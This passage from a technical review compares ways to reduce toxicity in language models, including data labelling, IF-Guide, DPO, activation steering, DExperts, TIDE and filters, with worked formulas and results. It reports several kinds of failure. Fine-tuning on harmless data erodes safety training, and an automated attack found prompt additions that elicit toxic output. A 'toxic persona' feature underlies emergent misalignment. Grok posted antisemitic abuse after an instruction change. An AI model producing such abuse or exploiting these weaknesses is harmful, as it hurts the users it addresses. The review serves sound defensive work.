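The experiment also doesn't quite test Shao and colleagues' proposal to clean the data before a model first learns from it. Their four models had already been trained on ordinary data and were then trained further on a rewritten collection of hate speech. The results therefore show that rewritten text works well for fine-tuning. Detoxify also helped choose the rewrites and then scored the final models, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

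A developer can instead keep toxic text and label it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that helps to explain why this could work. A model without labels has to infer from the text so far what kind of document it is continuing:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, f) × P(f | text)

The sum runs over every kind of document f. Suppose there are only two kinds, and an insult has a probability of 0.2 in toxic documents and 0.001 in the rest. If a user's rude opening makes it 30 per cent likely that the document is toxic, the insult's probability is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.06. If the training documents had toxicity labels, the deployer can supply the label "non-toxic", and ideally the probability stays near 0.001 however rude the user is.

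Real models fall short of this. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method that puts a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post" before each training text. The method lowered the average toxicity score from 41 to 19 out of 100 on ToxiGen, the dataset of subtle hate speech, but only from 31 to 30 on RealToxicityPrompts.

### Tracing toxicity to particular training examples

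The text that a classifier flags as toxic may not be the text that makes a model toxic. IF-Guide, Coalson and colleagues' method, looks for the text that makes a model toxic by using influence functions. These estimate how a model's output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight, without retraining the model for each example.

The ordinary version of this technique did poorly. When Coalson and colleagues removed the most influential training examples, up to 10 per cent of the total, toxicity fell by at most a tenth. Removing half the data lowered it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. One problem was that high-scoring documents were full of harmless common tokens, such as "the" and punctuation marks.

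IF-Guide therefore scores individual tokens and subtracts their influence on harmless text. With the sign convention that a higher score means more toxicity, the score of a training token z is

score(z) = −(g_tox − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on token z, which lists how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. g_tox lists how each weight affects the probability of a set of toxic continuations, and g_safe does the same for harmless ones. H is the curvature matrix of the training error, and its inverse converts the token's gradient into an estimated shift in the weights. The superscript T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means that learning z would make toxic continuations more likely relative to harmless ones.

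IF-Guide flags the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2 per cent of the training data. Normal training rewards the model for giving each token a high probability. IF-Guide leaves the flagged tokens in the data but reverses the sign of that reward, so the model is penalised for predicting them.

IF-Guide reduced the billion-parameter Pythia model's toxicity probability from 59 to 6.5 per cent. Preference training, described below, reduced it only to 43 per cent, and the next-best method, which works during generation, reduced it to 14 per cent. IF-Guide also made the model somewhat less capable. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51 to 46 per cent, and its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 18.7 to 22.2.

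The ninefold reduction depends partly on the classifier used to measure it. Detoxify selected the toxic examples that IF-Guide worked from and also scored the results. Coalson and colleagues rescored the outputs with a different classifier, built for implicit toxicity, and found that IF-Guide reduced the probability of toxicity from 56 to 23 per cent. This reduction of about 2.4 times is a more cautious estimate, though the change of classifier may not explain the whole difference, because implicit abuse is harder to remove.

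IF-Guide can also be used to fine-tune an existing model, so a developer could try it without training a new one from scratch. Used this way, it cut toxicity probability by a factor of about four to eight and raised perplexity by at most 0.5 per cent.

### Fine-tuning on acceptable answers and preference pairs

Fine-tuning is the usual way to make a base model less toxic. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The share of toxic outputs fell from 7.8 to 4.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.6 to 0.6 per cent for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

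In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate acceptable answers. Preference training also uses bad answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and learns from pairs of answers directly. For one pair, its loss (the number that training tries to lower) is

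loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

- x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and θ stands for its weights.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.
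- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a bank customer asks why a card has stopped working. The preferred answer apologizes and offers to check, and the rejected one calls the customer an idiot. The original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.04. Real probabilities for whole answers are far smaller, but only the ratios matter. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69.

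After some training, the polite answer has a probability of 0.03 and the insult 0.01. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.25, and the difference between their logarithms is log 6, or 1.79. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.179), or about 0.61, and the push to separate the two answers is still 91 per cent as strong as at the start. With β = 1, the loss is 0.15 and the push is only 29 per cent as strong as at the start. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the original.

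The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the polite answer fell to 0.01 and the insult to 0.0033, the loss would be the same, although the polite answer would be half as likely as before training. The missing probability could go to a different insult that appears in none of the pairs. Developers therefore still need to test what the model writes, even when the loss falls.

Good preference pairs are expensive if people have to write them. The self-reflective method in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* has the model produce its own. The model first answers thousands of prompts and flags toxic expressions in its answers, and the most frequent ones form a list of warning signs. When the model later generates a word on the list, it checks whether the sentence is toxic and, if so, rewrites it. DPO then uses the original as the rejected answer and the rewrite as the preferred one.

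With 20,000 ToxiGen prompts, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of toxic outputs from 39.5 to 20.0 per cent. Training on ParaDetox, a set of human-written pairs, lowered it to 27.8 per cent, and training on pairs generated with ChatGPT lowered it to 25.3 per cent. The best result was for Llama 3.2 3B, whose share fell from 33.7 to 8.0 per cent. MMLU scores held steady or rose in the published comparisons, but perplexity more than doubled for two of the four models.

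The method works because models produce abuse that they can recognise. The same Llama 3.1 model sorted ToxiGen sentences into toxic and harmless almost perfectly. But abuse that a model doesn't recognise never becomes a training pair, and the highest toxicity score stayed above 90 per cent for all four models. The training and test prompts also came from the same dataset, so the improvement could be smaller on other prompts.

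### Whether toxic knowledge is erased

A developer can also edit the weights directly. One approach records a model's internal activity on toxic and harmless text and takes the difference between the two averages, which gives a direction v associated with toxicity. If v has length 1, replacing a layer's output matrix W with (I − vvᵀ)W, where I is the identity matrix, removes the part of that layer's output that lies along v. Other methods find and alter particular associations stored in the weights. These edits take little computation, but Coalson and colleagues describe them as brittle and sometimes harmful to quality. Dan and colleagues warn that their effects across languages need careful checking, because the same direction can also represent emotion or group identity.

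Most of the evidence suggests that editing or fine-tuning a model does not erase what it learned about abuse. Coalson and colleagues took 426 prompts for which Pythia's next word would be toxic and examined what each layer of the model would predict. In the model trained with DPO, the probability of toxic words rose just as it did in the untreated model until the last three layers, where DPO lowered it only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the IF-Guide model, the probability never exceeded 0.004.

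An experiment by Coalson and colleagues casts doubt on their conclusion that IF-Guide avoids toxic concepts entirely. When they pushed the IF-Guide model's activity backwards along its own toxicity direction, toxicity probability rose to 100 per cent. A model that had never learned any abuse could hardly have produced it on every prompt. IF-Guide still seems to suppress toxicity earlier and more thoroughly than DPO, which has practical value. Under an automated attack that searches for harmful additions to a prompt, the IF-Guide model gave toxic outputs 22 per cent of the time, against roughly 40 per cent for the untreated and DPO models.

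Dormant behaviour can also return without any toxic training text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature inside a model that becomes more active after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. Artificially activating this feature in the original model made the model better at predicting the incorrect advice, so activating it during fine-tuning on such advice directly reduces the training error.

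### The dispute over filtering

Li and colleagues argue that some toxic text should stay in the initial training data, even if later training mostly hides toxicity. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones. If a model has seen little toxic text, suppressing toxicity may therefore disturb other abilities. With more examples, toxicity gets a clearer direction of its own, which later training can suppress with less effect on those abilities.

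To test this, they trained Olmo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Making 4chan 10 per cent of the data raised the base model's average toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts from 31 to 46 out of 100. After DPO, however, the 4chan model scored lower than the clean model, with 13 against 30 on RealToxicityPrompts and 27 against 39 on ToxiGen. The 4chan model also scored lower after supervised fine-tuning, but only by about two points.

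Ten per cent is more than the 2 to 4 per cent of toxic text that Mendu and colleagues found in ordinary web collections. A model trained on data with a more realistic 5 per cent of 4chan text scored 20 on RealToxicityPrompts after DPO, roughly half the benefit seen at ten per cent.

Li and colleagues' claim that this gives "a definitive answer" on whether to filter is too strong. They trained one type of small model, twice per setting, and their DPO data was general preferences that barely improved the clean model. Preference pairs aimed at toxicity might have closed the gap.

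*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect support. The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters from scratch, gave them safety training, fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The models complied with 38.8 per cent of these requests when trained on unfiltered data and 43.8 per cent when trained on only the safest documents. Adding harmful documents rewritten in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6 per cent. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and texts explaining why certain behaviour is harmful lowered it to 20.0 per cent. Special markers inside unsafe passages, combined with the other changes, lowered it to about 8 per cent. However, complying with a harmful request, such as one for malware, is not the same as producing toxic output, so these figures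 cannot settle the question for toxicity.

The best direct evidence for filtering is the fall from 59 to 36 per cent in Coalson and colleagues' experiment, but they did not apply preference training to the filtered models, and Li and colleagues' argument depends on that step. Results from filtering other subjects may not apply to toxicity. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing a subject such as medicine token by token made it easier to train refusals on that subject afterwards, while removing whole documents made it harder. A model can learn to refuse a subject by recognising that its words are unfamiliar, but this doesn't work for toxicity because most words in an insult also appear in harmless text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about AI rather than toxic text, found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models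 largely disappeared after later training.

These findings can be reconciled. In both Li's and Maini's experiments, clean data alone did badly once the models had been trained further. Rewriting, labelling and IF-Guide's penalties all use the toxic text in some form, and they make the difference between toxic and acceptable text explicit. A developer releasing a base model with no further training has good reason to filter. One who plans preference training should probably mark or rewrite toxic text before considering deletion, and compare the options on a small model taken through every training stage. All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

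### How later fine-tuning undoes the work

Deployers often fine-tune a model for their own task, and doing so can undo the developer's work to reduce toxicity even if the new data is harmless. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a public set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. They tested the models on 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and scored the outputs with a hate-speech classifier. For four of the models, they could also test the base version.

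| Model | Toxic outputs, base | Toxic outputs, developer's instruction-tuned version | Toxic outputs, after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 lost nearly all their improvement, and the older Gemma became more toxic than its base version. Two Microsoft Phi models also got worse. Llama 2 did not get worse, so the damage isn't inevitable, but it is hard to predict. Among models that hobbyists had modified to remove refusals, a Llama 2 version reached 10 per cent, while a Gemma 2 version stayed at 0.8 per cent.

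Newer research also finds that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, mostly by measuring compliance with harmful requests. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), fine-tuning on maths, sentiment or code data made two open models easier to attack. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites research in which 100 harmless examples were enough to severely damage safety, and notes that toxicity screening cannot catch such data because it contains nothing toxic. According to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to do the most harm.

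General damage to the model does not seem to explain why fine-tuning makes it less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests this on a small multilingual model. In one run, fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe replies in Korean, as judged by a safety classifier, by about 14 percentage points, while random changes of the same size to the weights produced no detectable rise. In another experiment, fine-tuning clearly improved the model's news summaries, but the Korean rate still rose by 4.5 points. So a deployer can't assume that a model that has become better at its job is still as safe as before. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for finding and repairing this loss of safety, cites evidence that safety training depends on a small part of the weight space, which training on new tasks tends to overwrite.

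Hosted fine-tuning has the same weakness. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes the usual service as one in which a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model on them, without repeating the expensive preference training afterwards. The provider's toxicity results therefore no longer apply to the fine-tuned model.

To limit the damage, *Unforgotten Safety* adapts continual-learning methods, which try to teach a model something new without making it forget what it knew. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that needs no training and can be applied after fine-tuning. Safety work done earlier in training may also last longer. After fine-tuning on maths, Maini and colleagues' standard models complied with harmful requests nearly four times as often as before, while those trained with rewritten and marked data got only slightly worse. Whichever remedy it uses, a deployer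 needs to run the same toxicity test before and after fine-tuning. *SafeTune* advises using several tests because their results can disagree.

### Transfer between languages

Developers have far more preference data in English than in most other languages. According to the research that Dan and colleagues survey, preference training in one language often helps in others. It carries over better when the feedback covers a broad and balanced set of languages and when the model represents the languages in similar ways internally. It carries over less reliably to languages with little training data, and it can worsen the model's writing in languages other than English.

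Damage can also spread between languages. One study in the survey suggests this may be because languages share some of the weights responsible for safety. The Korean results in *Lost in Refusal* show why testing only in English would not be enough for a product that also serves Korean speakers.

Even perfect transfer to other languages would carry over English norms. A model trained mainly on English preferences may suppress phrases that are ordinary in another culture, or miss a local insult. The deployer needs speakers of each language to check for both kinds of error.

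### Who can use each method, at what cost and how quickly

Only a developer can change a model's initial training data, and doing so takes large amounts of computing power and expertise, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods. The paper also notes that filtering a public dataset affects other models trained on it. Changes to the training data take effect only in the next model, and the developer has to choose a label before training starts. To control a different kind of abuse later, the developer may have to label the data and train again.

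Small experiments are affordable. Each of Li and colleagues' models took less than 12 hours to train on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or under 192 chip-hours. IF-Guide takes about 7.5 hours on one such chip to score a billion tokens with a small stand-in model, compared with 145 hours for a larger model without shortcuts. At the faster rate, a trillion tokens would take 7,500 chip-hours, or about three days on 100 chips. A large developer could manage that, but most deployers could not.

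Fine-tuning is far cheaper, and many deployers can do it themselves. Hawkins and colleagues trained each of their models on a single low-end T4 chip in Google's Colab service. Because fine-tuning is so cheap, accidental damage is common enough to worry about. *Safety Direction Adapter* counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Collecting suitable pairs and testing the result in every language the product supports will often take a deployer longer than the training.

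Weight editing can be faster still, since some edits need only a few thousand example texts and no training run, but a deployer renting a closed model can't do it. If that deployer's chatbot insults a customer and the developer offers no fine-tuning, the deployer can report the fault and wait for a new version. In the meantime, it can only make fixes outside the model's weights.

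## Steering generation with instructions, altered word probabilities and internal adjustments

Deployers can also reduce toxic outputs without changing a model's weights. They can give the model instructions, alter the probabilities of candidate words as it generates text, or adjust its internal activity. Each method takes effect immediately, and switching it off restores the original model. But most of the evidence comes from small base models, and only instructions are sure to be available through a closed interface.

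### What a system prompt can and can't do

A system prompt can set a chatbot's tone and persona, list subjects to avoid, and specify how to respond to abuse. A bank's prompt might tell its chatbot never to insult customers, even those who have insulted it, and to offer a human colleague if the abuse continues. A prompt can also draw distinctions that suit one product, such as allowing a history tutor to quote a slur from an old newspaper but not to apply it to anyone. Editing the prompt takes minutes and needs no training run, so deployers often try it first after an incident.

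However, the prompt shows what the deployer asked for, which is weak evidence of what the model will do. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, points out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. In terms of Castillo and colleagues' formula, an instruction is more text from which the model infers what kind of document it is continuing. The model also draws on the user's messages and any retrieved posts, which may conflict with the instruction.

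*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared a safety instruction, refined over several rounds, with methods that adjust a model's internal activity. The instruction barely affected the fluency of Gemma 2 2B, whose perplexity rose from 23.0 to 23.5. But two language-model judges picked the instructed model's answers over the unmodified model's only 42 and 46 per cent of the time. The instruction also shifted behaviour less than the best internal adjustments did, except when those applied to very few tokens. The test used base models, so it probably understates what a safety instruction can do for a commercial chatbot.

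### How an instruction made Grok toxic

In July 2025, a change of instructions caused xAI's Grok, a chatbot already replying to users on X, to post antisemitic abuse. Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reported that Grok had suggested Hitler would be the best person to deal with anti-white hatred and had blamed people with Jewish surnames for extreme anti-white activism. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

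xAI gave its explanation a few days later. According to the timeline in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company updated some code that Grok depended on at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update unexpectedly added a set of outdated instructions on how to interpret X users' posts, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI paused Grok's replies on the evening of July 8 and later removed the old code.

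To find the cause, xAI removed parts of the instructions and ran other experiments. In findings that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, it blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third instructed it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". xAI found that these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

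The second instruction shows why prompts are hard to check just by reading them. Matching the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about football but abusive in a hateful one. Tests on ordinary posts would probably have missed the problem, so testers need to try new instructions on hostile threads too.

Early news reports blamed a different line, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. xAI had added it over the previous weekend and removed it on July 8. Journalists could see this line because xAI published Grok's system prompt, but the instructions that xAI later blamed had come in through a code update. A published prompt may therefore not include everything the model receives. To know which instructions are in force, a deployer has to log the full text sent to the model. It also has to repeat its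 toxicity tests whenever that text changes, even by accident.

In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The change on July 7 was independent of the model, but it doesn't fully explain the abuse. The instructions didn't mention Hitler or Jewish surnames, so that material must have come from the model's training or from the posts it was reading. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, similarly concluded that both had probably played a role. A model with stronger safety training might have followed the same instructions and produced nothing worse than rudeness.

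### Changing the probabilities of words

A more direct approach is to alter the probability of each candidate word just before the software picks one. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, do this with two extra models. They fine-tuned one, the "expert", on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the other, the "anti-expert", on comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step, all three models give a score z to every possible next word (strictly, every token), and the new probabilities are

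softmax(z_base + α(z_expert − z_anti-expert))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 gives the original model.

Suppose the text so far is "Your new colleague is an absolute", and the vocabulary has only three words.

| Next word | Base score | Expert score | Anti-expert score | Probability before | Probability with α = 1.5 |
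|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 62.9% | 2.6% |
| delight | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 23.1% | 85.8% |
| beginner | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.0% | 11.6% |

The score for "idiot" becomes 2 + 1.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, and the score for "delight" becomes 1 + 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5. The expert and anti-expert give "beginner" the same score, so its final score stays at 0.5. With α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues used, the probability of "idiot" falls to 0.6 per cent. But the sentence now almost always ends in praise, whatever the colleague is like. This is one way strong steering can damage a text's content.

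To keep the output fluent, DExperts first discards words to which the base model assigns a very low probability, so the two extra models can't reintroduce them. Liu and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 outputs per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic output fell from 52 to 13 per cent, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. Human raters found the steered text as fluent as the original. GeDi, an earlier method, reduced the share only to 22 per cent and raised perplexity to 60.

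Making the anti-expert takes little data or computing time. Training the two extra models on about 650 comments each took roughly three minutes on one GPU and was enough to match GeDi's reduction in toxicity. A deployer with a particular problem, such as insults about customers' debts, could plausibly collect that many examples.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the 2026 replication, used GPT-2 Small with α = 1.5. DExperts reduced the share of toxic outputs on RealToxicityPrompts from 4.2 per cent to zero. On ToxiGen's prompts for implicit hate, 1.5 per cent of the steered outputs were toxic, including stereotypes presented as statistics and put-downs worded as compliments. The replication attributes these failures to the anti-expert's training on mostly explicit abuse. The example above suggests that if the two models assign similar probabilities to each word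 in a polite stereotype, the formula barely changes those probabilities.

It isn't clear how much worse DExperts does on implicit hate, because the replication gives no ToxiGen figure for the untreated model. The true share may also be higher than 1.5 per cent, since Perspective API, which tends to miss implicit hate, scored the outputs.

In the replication, DExperts also made generation ten times slower, increasing the time for a 20-token output from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three equally large models one after another would explain only a threefold slowdown, so better engineering could probably eliminate much of the remaining delay. Using smaller extra models would also speed up generation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, small ones reduced toxicity as much as large ones, although perplexity rose to 38.

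The replication describes a "double penalty" on ToxiGen, where outputs were slower, at 3.2 seconds, and more often toxic. But those outputs could be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, and at the same speed per token, the extra length alone would have brought the time to 3.0 seconds.

DExperts performed much less well in a retest under different conditions. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tested it on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially difficult prompts and a temperature of 0.1, at which the model almost always chooses its highest-scoring word. DExperts reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output in three attempts only from 64 to 56 per cent. At such a low temperature, changing the scores has little effect unless it changes which word scores highest. Many products run at low temperatures to get consistent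 answers, so a deployer would have to test DExperts at the temperature its product uses.

DExperts needs the base model's scores for candidate words, but not its weights. Liu and colleagues also applied it to GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's interface, which at the time returned the 100 most likely next tokens, and toxicity probability fell from 52 to 11 per cent. A deployer doing this has to choose each token itself and send the text back for the next one, which is slow. The extra models must also use the same tokens as the base model, or the scores won't correspond. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are base models from 2020 or earlier, and none of these tests included a current instruction-tuned model.

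### Steering a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Activation steering changes these numbers during generation. It uses a direction v associated with toxicity, like the one that some weight edits remove permanently, and moves the activity h away from it:

h′ = h − m × s × v

Here s is the strength of the push, and m is 1 for tokens that the software steers and 0 for the rest. The simplest version steers every token, including the many that would not have been toxic, and this badly degrades the text. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token of Gemma 2 2B's answers to ordinary instructions, perplexity rose from 23.0 to 41.2 and the text became more repetitive.

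Their solution is to steer only some tokens and choose them carefully. For each token, their method measures how far the model's activity falls short of a target level of non-toxicity. It then steers with probability

p = p₀ + aE + bĒ

where E is the shortfall at the current token, Ē is a running average over recent tokens, and p₀, a and b are constants. The software keeps p between 0 and 1. The average makes the method respond more to a passage that is drifting towards abuse than to one odd word. With about half the tokens steered, perplexity was 23.9, and the two judges picked the steered answers over the originals about 56 per cent of the time. Steering a random half gave a perplexity of 30.2 and, like the other selection rules, shifted behaviour less.

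*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the strength of the adjustment for each token. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates how toxic the model's current activity looks, from 0 to 1, and the software applies that fraction of the full adjustment. The method needs only 96 example sentences: 32 toxic ones, 32 harmless ones to steer towards, and 32 more that should stay unchanged.

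The researchers added this scaling to several existing steering methods and tested them on prompts from real chatbot conversations. The table shows results with and without the scaling for one of those methods, which adds a fixed direction to the activity.

| Model | Toxicity, untreated | With steering at full strength | With scaled steering | Perplexity, untreated and scaled | MMLU score, untreated and scaled |
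|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 13.7, 14.2 | 60.8%, 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 14.8, 14.8 | 53.1%, 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 10.7, 11.0 | 74.2%, 73.0% |

The side effects look small partly because the researchers chose, for each method, the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping perplexity within 5 per cent of the original and MMLU within 3 per cent. They chose these strengths using the same results they report, so a deployer should expect somewhat worse results on new prompts.

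Another experiment shows that unnecessary steering can spoil harmless output. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from bananas, as a stand-in for toxic content, and then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons. Ordinary steering turned the tale into a passage about programming, while scaled steering let the model continue the story. They also steered an image generator to blur pictures of six subjects, including phones and castles. Ordinary steering blurred everything, but scaled steering mostly left pictures of other subjects unchanged. They avoided toxic images for ethical reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would suppress them.

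*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a method that varies the steering strength from layer to layer. It reports still larger reductions, with toxicity up to 8.2 times lower on Gemma 2 2B and 8.1 times lower on Llama 3 8B, and little loss of quality.

Activation steering requires access to the model's internal activity while it runs, so in practice a deployer needs the weights. The toxicity results above come from base models, or from models listed under names that normally mean the base version. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) applies the technique to instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, although even these date from 2024. An instruction-tuned model usually has less toxicity to remove, and the loss of fluency may not shrink in proportion, so the trade-off could be worse than in the table.

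### Blending in a second model at the last layer

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, change only the last layer's activity. They train a small "calibration" model with three layers on safety examples, and then learn a matrix A that translates its activity into the larger model's terms. During generation, both models read the prompt, and the software replaces the larger model's final activity with

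0.1 × A × h_small + 0.9 × h_large

One small model can in principle serve several large ones, which would be convenient for a company that runs many products.

The reductions were small, however. On 1,199 difficult prompts, the toxicity score of an uncensored chat model fell from 41.6 to 41.1, and that of a medical model from 46.18 to 46.17. A finance model's score fell the most, from 41.9 to 38.6, while its perplexity rose from 7.1 to 7.4. Perplexity hardly changed for the chat and medical models, but rose from 5.6 to 6.2 for the fourth model. Tian and colleagues argue that the effect on the text is larger than the scores indicate. Their two published examples don't support this well, because both steered replies are the same phrase, "up the upcoming re-election", which makes no sense after the second prompt.

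The method has to read and replace the large model's final-layer activity, so it can't be used through a closed interface. All four test models derive from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. On this evidence, a deployer has little reason to use the method.

### Adjusting the prompt's numbers

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method leaves the model alone and changes its input. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. The method, TIDE, searches for slightly different embeddings that lead to a less toxic reply:

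1. The model writes a reply, and a toxicity classifier scores it. If the score is below 0.5, the search stops.
2. The software makes 8 or 16 copies of the prompt's embeddings with a little random noise added to each, and the model replies to every copy.
3. The software compares the new scores with the old one and estimates which direction in the embeddings raises toxicity.
4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction, and the process repeats.

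The estimate in step 3 is

g = (1/N) × Σ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ × Uᵢ

where X is the original set of embeddings, Uᵢ is the noise in copy i, μ sets the size of the noise, N is the number of copies, and Φ is the toxicity score of the resulting reply. Noise that makes the reply more toxic counts towards g, and noise that makes it less toxic counts against it. The changes are so small that converting the final embeddings back into words gives exactly the original prompt.

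On the same 1,199 difficult prompts, TIDE reduced the share that produced a toxic reply from 62 to 6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 30 to 0.3 per cent for Qwen3 4B. Perplexity rose from 3.5 to 5.2 for Llama and hardly changed for Qwen. The Llama search took 9 seconds per prompt on average, though half the prompts took 3.3 seconds or less. RAD, which adjusts word probabilities using a trained scoring model, took about one second.

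These results partly reflect how TIDE works. It keeps going until Perspective API scores a reply below 0.5, and the main results then count the replies that Perspective API scores above 0.5. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the Llama outputs with Detoxify, the average worst score was almost the same for TIDE (0.123) and RAD (0.127) at a similar perplexity. On Qwen, TIDE's score was still clearly lower, at 0.091 against 0.237 for RAD. The comparison also leaves out the much simpler method of generating the same number of replies at a higher temperature and keeping the least toxic one.

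"Without training" means that the deployer doesn't have to train anything, but TIDE still depends on a toxicity classifier that someone else has trained, and it inherits that classifier's blind spots. It has to feed the model altered embeddings, which an ordinary text interface doesn't accept, though it doesn't need access to the model's weights or internal activity. The researchers tested models without safety training because those produce more toxic text, so the results don't show how much TIDE would improve a current chatbot.

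### What a deployer can use

| Method | Access it needs | Usable through a closed interface? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Text input | Yes |
| DExperts | Scores for candidate words, and control over which one comes next | Only if the interface returns enough scores |
| Activation steering | Internal activity during generation | No |
| Output-layer fusion | Final-layer activity during generation | No |
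| TIDE | Input embeddings and a toxicity classifier | Only if the interface accepts embeddings |

A bank that rents a closed model can usually use only one of these methods, the system prompt. It is worth using as long as the bank tests every change to it.

A deployer that runs an open model has more options. Scaled or selective activation steering looks like the best one to try first, because it has reduced toxicity in several fairly recent models with only a small loss of fluency and adds little computation. The deployer would still need to measure toxicity and the quality of ordinary answers on its own instruction-tuned model.

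None of these methods protects an open model after someone else downloads it. The new user can leave the steering out or reverse it to produce more abusive text, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge for DExperts. A developer that publishes its weights therefore can't count on steering to protect people who encounter the model in other companies' products.

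## Filtering inputs and outputs

A filter checks content outside the model, so even a bank that rents a closed model can add one and change it without waiting for the developer. But the model itself remains just as likely to produce abuse, and every filter makes errors, letting some abuse through and blocking some harmless replies.

### One request through two filters

Suppose a customer tells the bank's chatbot, "Your colleague called me a stupid cow. How do I complain?" An input filter scores this message before the model receives it. A crude filter would block the complaint because it contains an insult. If the message passes, the model writes a reply, and an output filter scores the reply before the customer sees it. The output filter should also receive the customer's message, because a reply such as "He was right" is abusive only in context.

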